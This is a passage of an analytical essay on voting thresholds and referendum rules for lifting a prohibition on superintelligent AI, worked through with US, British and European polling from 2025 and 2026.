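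All three results could come from the same public. Suppose that of 1,000 people, 442 favour lifting the prohibition, 408 oppose it and 150 never vote. If everyone with an opinion votes, yes gets 52%. If 79% of supporters and 62% of opponents vote, yes gets 58%. If 71% of supporters but only a third of opponents vote, it gets 70%. Superintelligence would then meet the two-thirds threshold only when most opponents stayed at home. It would meet the 40% approval quorum only when everyone with an opinion voted, and yes would lead by just 34 votes.

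Under the rejection quorum, a proposal fails if at least a quarter of the electorate votes no. In the 58% case, the threshold is 250 no votes and opponents cast 252, so the proposal fails. It would have passed if three opponents had stayed at home.

Suppose a double majority requires a proposal to win six of ten equal-sized regions as well as the overall vote. A proposal with 58% overall fails if five regions vote 67% yes and the other five 49%, an ordinary amount of regional variation. At 52% overall, a split of 55% and 49% is enough to defeat it. At 70%, five regions would have to vote 91% yes while the other five voted 49%, which hardly ever happens. The European Union's percentages would require seven of the ten regions, if each region's government voted as its people had.

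### What Americans told pollsters

No country has held a referendum on superintelligence, but pollsters have asked Americans about it several times. For FLI's best-known survey, the firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". The description mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks" (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, Bryson Gillette, 2025).

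The firm classed 64% of respondents as "not bought in". Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits this group into the 30% who said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI and the 34% who said that development should wait for confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe. The firm classed another 16% as "bought in" because they wanted development to proceed through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, and a further 16% as ambiguous.

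Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) emphasises that only 5% support "the status quo of fast, unregulated development". That figure counts only respondents who chose "as quickly as possible". Those who chose normal business processes were arguably describing the status quo too, so 16% is a fairer estimate of its support. The same survey found 64% in favour of an immediate pause on advanced AI, but that was a separate question, and the matching figure is a coincidence.

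The survey behind the 64% tested only the safety condition in FLI's statement, because none of the answers mentioned public buy-in, though the blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, treats the figure as agreement with the statement. FLI came much closer to the statement's wording in a poll of 1,004 likely voters on 19 and 20 February 2026, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. Respondents rated the principle that superintelligence should "be prohibited until there is broad scientific consensus" on safety and control, "with strong public support". According to Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026), 45% strongly agreed, 24% somewhat agreed, 24% were not sure and 9% disagreed. The 69% total probably overstates support for the statement. Before that question, respondents had chosen between six pairs of positions on AI and rated two principles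 about keeping humans in charge, which may have made them more likely to agree.

In September 2026 the progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about Sanders and Casar's plan to pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently. The results, published on 9 September, were 68% in favour and 25% against, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026). Respondents who liked the pause but not the permanent ban had to accept or reject both. They may also have had different systems in mind. Common Dreams describes the ban as covering AI that surpasses human cognition and resists being shut down, but Sanders and Casar's broader definition also covers systems that could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity".

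Support was lower when the question was about companies. In a Bryson Gillette poll of 1,000 registered voters at the end of September 2026, 58% opposed companies building AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything". *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) adds that 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. If 58% voted for a ban in a referendum with 60% turnout, the outcome would match the first result in the table above.

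In Blue Rose Research's November 2026 survey of just over 2,000 adults, opposition within the same sample depended heavily on the question's wording. While 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI and 58% would press a button to stop AI from advancing, only 45% wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist at all (Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*). A September CBS News poll, *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

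The alternative offered to voters makes an even bigger difference. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for public oversight of AI, gave 1,007 likely voters a series of forced choices. A ban on more powerful systems lost to mandatory safety standards by 66% to 21%, but a temporary ban beat having no regulation by 63% to 17% (AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*). Changing the alternative thus moved support for a ban by 42 points, while moving from a simple majority to two-thirds raises the threshold by 17.

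Answering a poll differs from voting because it takes little effort and decides nothing. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Some of the other 94% might not turn out for a referendum on AI. Opinions can also change once people hear the other side, though they don't always. In a University of Maryland survey on a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, between 60% and 64% found the arguments against the treaty convincing, but 74% still favoured it.

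### Counting by state and by country

A double majority needs results for each region, and national polls are far too small to supply them. A random sample of 1,300 Americans includes about two people from Wyoming. A poll with a five-point margin of error in every state would need nearly 20,000 respondents.

The September poll does allow a rough estimate, because it gives support for the bill by party: 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and 63% among Republicans. If opinion differs between states only because their mix of parties differs, even an entirely Republican state would back the ban with 63%, so the ban would win a majority in all 50 states and pass under a double majority. The result would be much closer under a rule requiring two-thirds in most states. A state with 60% Republicans, 25% Democrats and 15% independents would give the ban 66.3%, just short of two-thirds.

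Surveys of individual states suggest that support for regulating AI is widespread, but their questions don't cover superintelligence. AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) reports that battleground voters want guardrails on AI, based on a February survey of 3,969 likely voters in eight states, including Alaska, Georgia and Michigan. Voice of the People's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) found bipartisan agreement on most AI policies in every battleground it surveyed. However, its researchers had picked policies with bipartisan support in earlier surveys, so agreement was likely.

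A proposal to build superintelligence would also fail under a double majority by age, because it would lose by a wide margin even in a separate vote among people under 35. They were 39% of the "bought in" group in FLI's 2025 survey but are about 29% of American adults, which implies that roughly 22% of them were bought in, compared with 16% of all adults.

Outside the United States, the most direct figure is from Britain, where 60% of 2,344 adults told YouGov they favoured banning "smarter-than-human" AI, according to Slashdot's *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows*. In the same poll, 87% wanted developers to prove their systems were safe before release. A separate 2025 YouGov study found that majorities of 55% to 73% in each of France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania and Spain thought effective regulation mattered more than encouraging development.

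Those seven countries have about 74% of the EU's population. If their governments followed public opinion, they would meet the Council's population requirement but still need eight more states. Supporting regulation is also a much weaker position than supporting a ban. Together with Britain and the United States, the seven countries have only about 9% of the world's population. A worldwide double majority would depend mostly on India, China and dozens of smaller countries that these polls did not cover.

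### How the default changes the verdict

Answers backing a restriction can be counted as votes for a ban if development is the default, or as votes against building if prohibition is the default. The table requires a two-thirds majority to pass a ban but only a simple majority to approve building. It assumes that everyone who did not back the restriction would vote to build, which is generous to the building side.

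| Poll | Share backing the restriction | A ban, if it needs two-thirds | Building, if it needs a simple majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| US likely voters, February 2026 (Future of Life Institute) | 69% | Passes | Fails |
| US likely voters, September 2026 (Common Dreams) | 68% | Passes | Fails |
| US adults, autumn 2025 (Bryson Gillette) | 64% | Fails | Fails |
| British adults (Slashdot) | 60% | Fails | Fails |
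| US registered voters, September 2026 (Mousicos) | 58% | Fails | Fails |
| US adults, November 2026, no superintelligent agents at all (Teslo) | 45% | Fails | Could pass, with up to 55% |

In the middle three rows, neither side can get what it wants from a vote, so the default stays in place. Superintelligence would be legal in a country that started without a prohibition and illegal in one that started with it, even if the two publics held identical views. If both questions needed two-thirds, the default would stay in place whenever support was between one-third and two-thirds. For a threshold *T*, the width of this range is 2*T* − 1, which is 10 percentage points at 55%, 33 at two-thirds and 50 at three-quarters.

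Small differences near the threshold are unreliable. The September poll's 68% is 1.3 points above two-thirds, which is less than the margin of error for a sample of that size. Whether the 2025 survey's 64% reaches two-thirds depends on how one counts people without a clear answer. The share rises to exactly two-thirds (64 out of 96) if one excludes the 4% who were not bought in, ambiguous or opposed, and to 80% if one also excludes the ambiguous group.

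If building needs approval, it would fail under almost every rule compared here, given these figures. In the 2025 survey, the 16% who were bought in fall short of a 25% approval quorum even if all of them vote, and they lose to the 64% under a simple majority. The September poll is only slightly better for building. If the 25% who opposed the bill all voted to build and the 68% who supported it all voted against, yes would get 27% of the vote. Building could win approval only if opponents misjudged the rule, for example if a turnout quorum led most of them to boycott.

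Those figures, however, describe opinion before any scientific consensus on safety. The 34% who wanted confirmation first might vote yes once they had it, which would put 50% in favour and 30% opposed, with 16% ambiguous. If everyone in these groups voted, a 60% rule would need about half of the ambiguous group to say yes, and a two-thirds rule would need nearly all of it, 14 of the 16 points. The order of FLI's two conditions could therefore decide the result, because supporters of building would have no chance in a vote held before the scientists agreed, while a vote held afterwards might be close.

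### Five tests

The next table judges each rule as a way of lifting a prohibition, with the prohibition staying in force after a failed vote.

| Rule | Protection against a wrong yes | Resistance to gaming | Minorities protected | Risk of permanent deadlock | Would the losers accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Weak | Good | None | Low | Doubtful after a close yes |
| Two-thirds | Good, unless most voters share an error | Good | Any third of those voting | Moderate | Yes, if both sides agreed to it first |
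| 50% turnout quorum | Unpredictable | Poor, because boycotts work | Mainly organised opponents | High | Doubtful |
| 40% approval quorum | Good at low turnout, weak at high turnout | Fair, but the date matters | People who don't vote | Moderate to high | Doubtful if low turnout decides it |
| Double majority of regions | Weak if opinion is evenly spread | Good | Regional ones | Moderate | Probably, where the rule is old |
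| Qualified majority of states | Depends on the governments | Fair, since votes can be bought | Groups of states | Moderate | Doubtful where governments ignore their voters |
| Consensus of the United States and China | Good while they distrust each other | Poor, with two governments to persuade | None elsewhere | High, until they agree | Unlikely in other countries |
| Two simple majorities, years apart | Good against a passing mood | Good | None | Low | Fairly likely |

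The turnout quorum does no better than the 40% approval quorum on any of the tests, so there is little reason to consider it further. The other choices involve trade-offs, mostly between preventing a mistaken approval and avoiding deadlock.

Under a two-thirds rule, how serious the deadlock would be depends on the people who say "never", who made up 30% of respondents in the 2025 survey. They could not block approval alone if everybody voted, but people with strong views are more likely to vote. If turnout were 80% in the "never" group and 60% among everyone else, and everyone else voted yes, the yes share would be about 64%. The prohibition would then continue even though scientists considered the system safe, whereas under a 60% rule it would end. Some of the 30% might change their minds, particularly if scientists did agree. Supporters of a prohibition may also consider this kind of deadlock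 an intended effect of the rule.

None of the thresholds in the table would stop whoever writes the ballot from gaming the vote by offering a misleading choice. A government that wanted superintelligence could offer only a supervised national project or unregulated development, and win a large majority from people who wanted neither. Opponents could do the same by making an unregulated launch the only alternative to prohibition. Setting the ballot wording in the treaty or law that creates the prohibition would help more than raising the threshold by a few points.

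The column on minorities covers only groups that want to keep the prohibition. None of these rules would help a minority that wanted it lifted, such as patients hoping for a cure.

Acceptance is the hardest test to judge because a side can lose either by getting fewer votes or by getting more votes and still missing the threshold. The second kind of loss is more likely to cause anger, as it did in Scotland in 1979 and British Columbia in 2005. But only supporters of superintelligence can lose that way, and they can try again, so opponents' acceptance matters more.

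### Who chooses the rule

Choosing a threshold requires a decision, which needs its own threshold. FLI avoids this problem in its statement by giving no number. In a remark quoted by thezvi, the policy analyst Dean Ball objected that any workable version of the statement's policy "would not feel nice to sign". Max Tegmark, FLI's president, replied that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". But governments eventually had to choose an age, and they would have to choose a threshold for superintelligence too.

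Barbera and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, study which voting rules would last if people could vote to replace them. They model a constitution as a pair of rules, one for ordinary decisions and one for changing the ordinary rule. People don't know exactly which proposals will come up, but some expect to favour change more often than others and so prefer a lower threshold. A constitution is "self-stable" if too few people want a different ordinary rule to meet the threshold for changing it. Barbera and Jackson argue that only self-stable constitutions endure, and prove that at least one exists for every society.

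Suppose a country uses the same threshold for lifting the prohibition and for changing the threshold itself. Thirty percent of its people want a simple majority, 40% want a 60% majority and 30% want a two-thirds majority. Given two thresholds, each person prefers the one closer to their favourite.

- If a simple majority is in force, 70% would rather have 60%, so they replace it.
- If 60% is in force, only 30% want something lower and 30% something higher, so it survives.
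- If two-thirds is in force, 70% would rather have 60%, which is enough to replace it even under a two-thirds rule.

Only the 60% threshold lasts. But if the groups are 45%, 20% and 35%, then 65% prefer the 60% threshold to two-thirds, which is too few to change a two-thirds rule. Both thresholds are then self-stable, and whichever the country adopts first will stay. Self-stability can therefore rule out some thresholds without identifying a single best one.

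An earlier version of *Choosing How to Choose* found that when the same rule governs both decisions, some societies would vote to replace any rule they had. If people prefer thresholds closer to their favourite, this can happen only when most people want a threshold below one half, which would let a minority approve changes. This is unlikely to be a problem for votes on superintelligence.

Using different rules for the two decisions creates a more practical danger. If lifting the prohibition takes two-thirds but changing that requirement takes a simple majority, 58% of voters can lower the threshold and then lift the prohibition, so the lower threshold is the effective one. If both decisions take two-thirds, any group large enough to change the rule can already lift the prohibition without changing it.

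Barbera and Jackson's model also depends on people being unsure which side they will take in future votes. Many people already know which side they would take on superintelligence, so they would probably judge a threshold by the result it gave.

A threshold that can survive a repeal vote under its own terms might not have been adopted under them. Florida's 60% requirement for constitutional amendments passed with 57.8%, so it would have failed under its own terms. *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions* calls a rule inconsistent if it rejects itself when people use it to choose among rules. Florida's requirement has still lasted, because repealing it now takes 60%.

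Support for the ban in the September 2026 poll was about one percentage point above two-thirds. If all those supporters also wanted a two-thirds requirement for lifting the ban, they could have adopted that requirement by a two-thirds vote. Support was 58% in Bryson Gillette's poll later that month, so supporters would have had to adopt the requirement under a lower threshold than the one it imposed, as Florida did.
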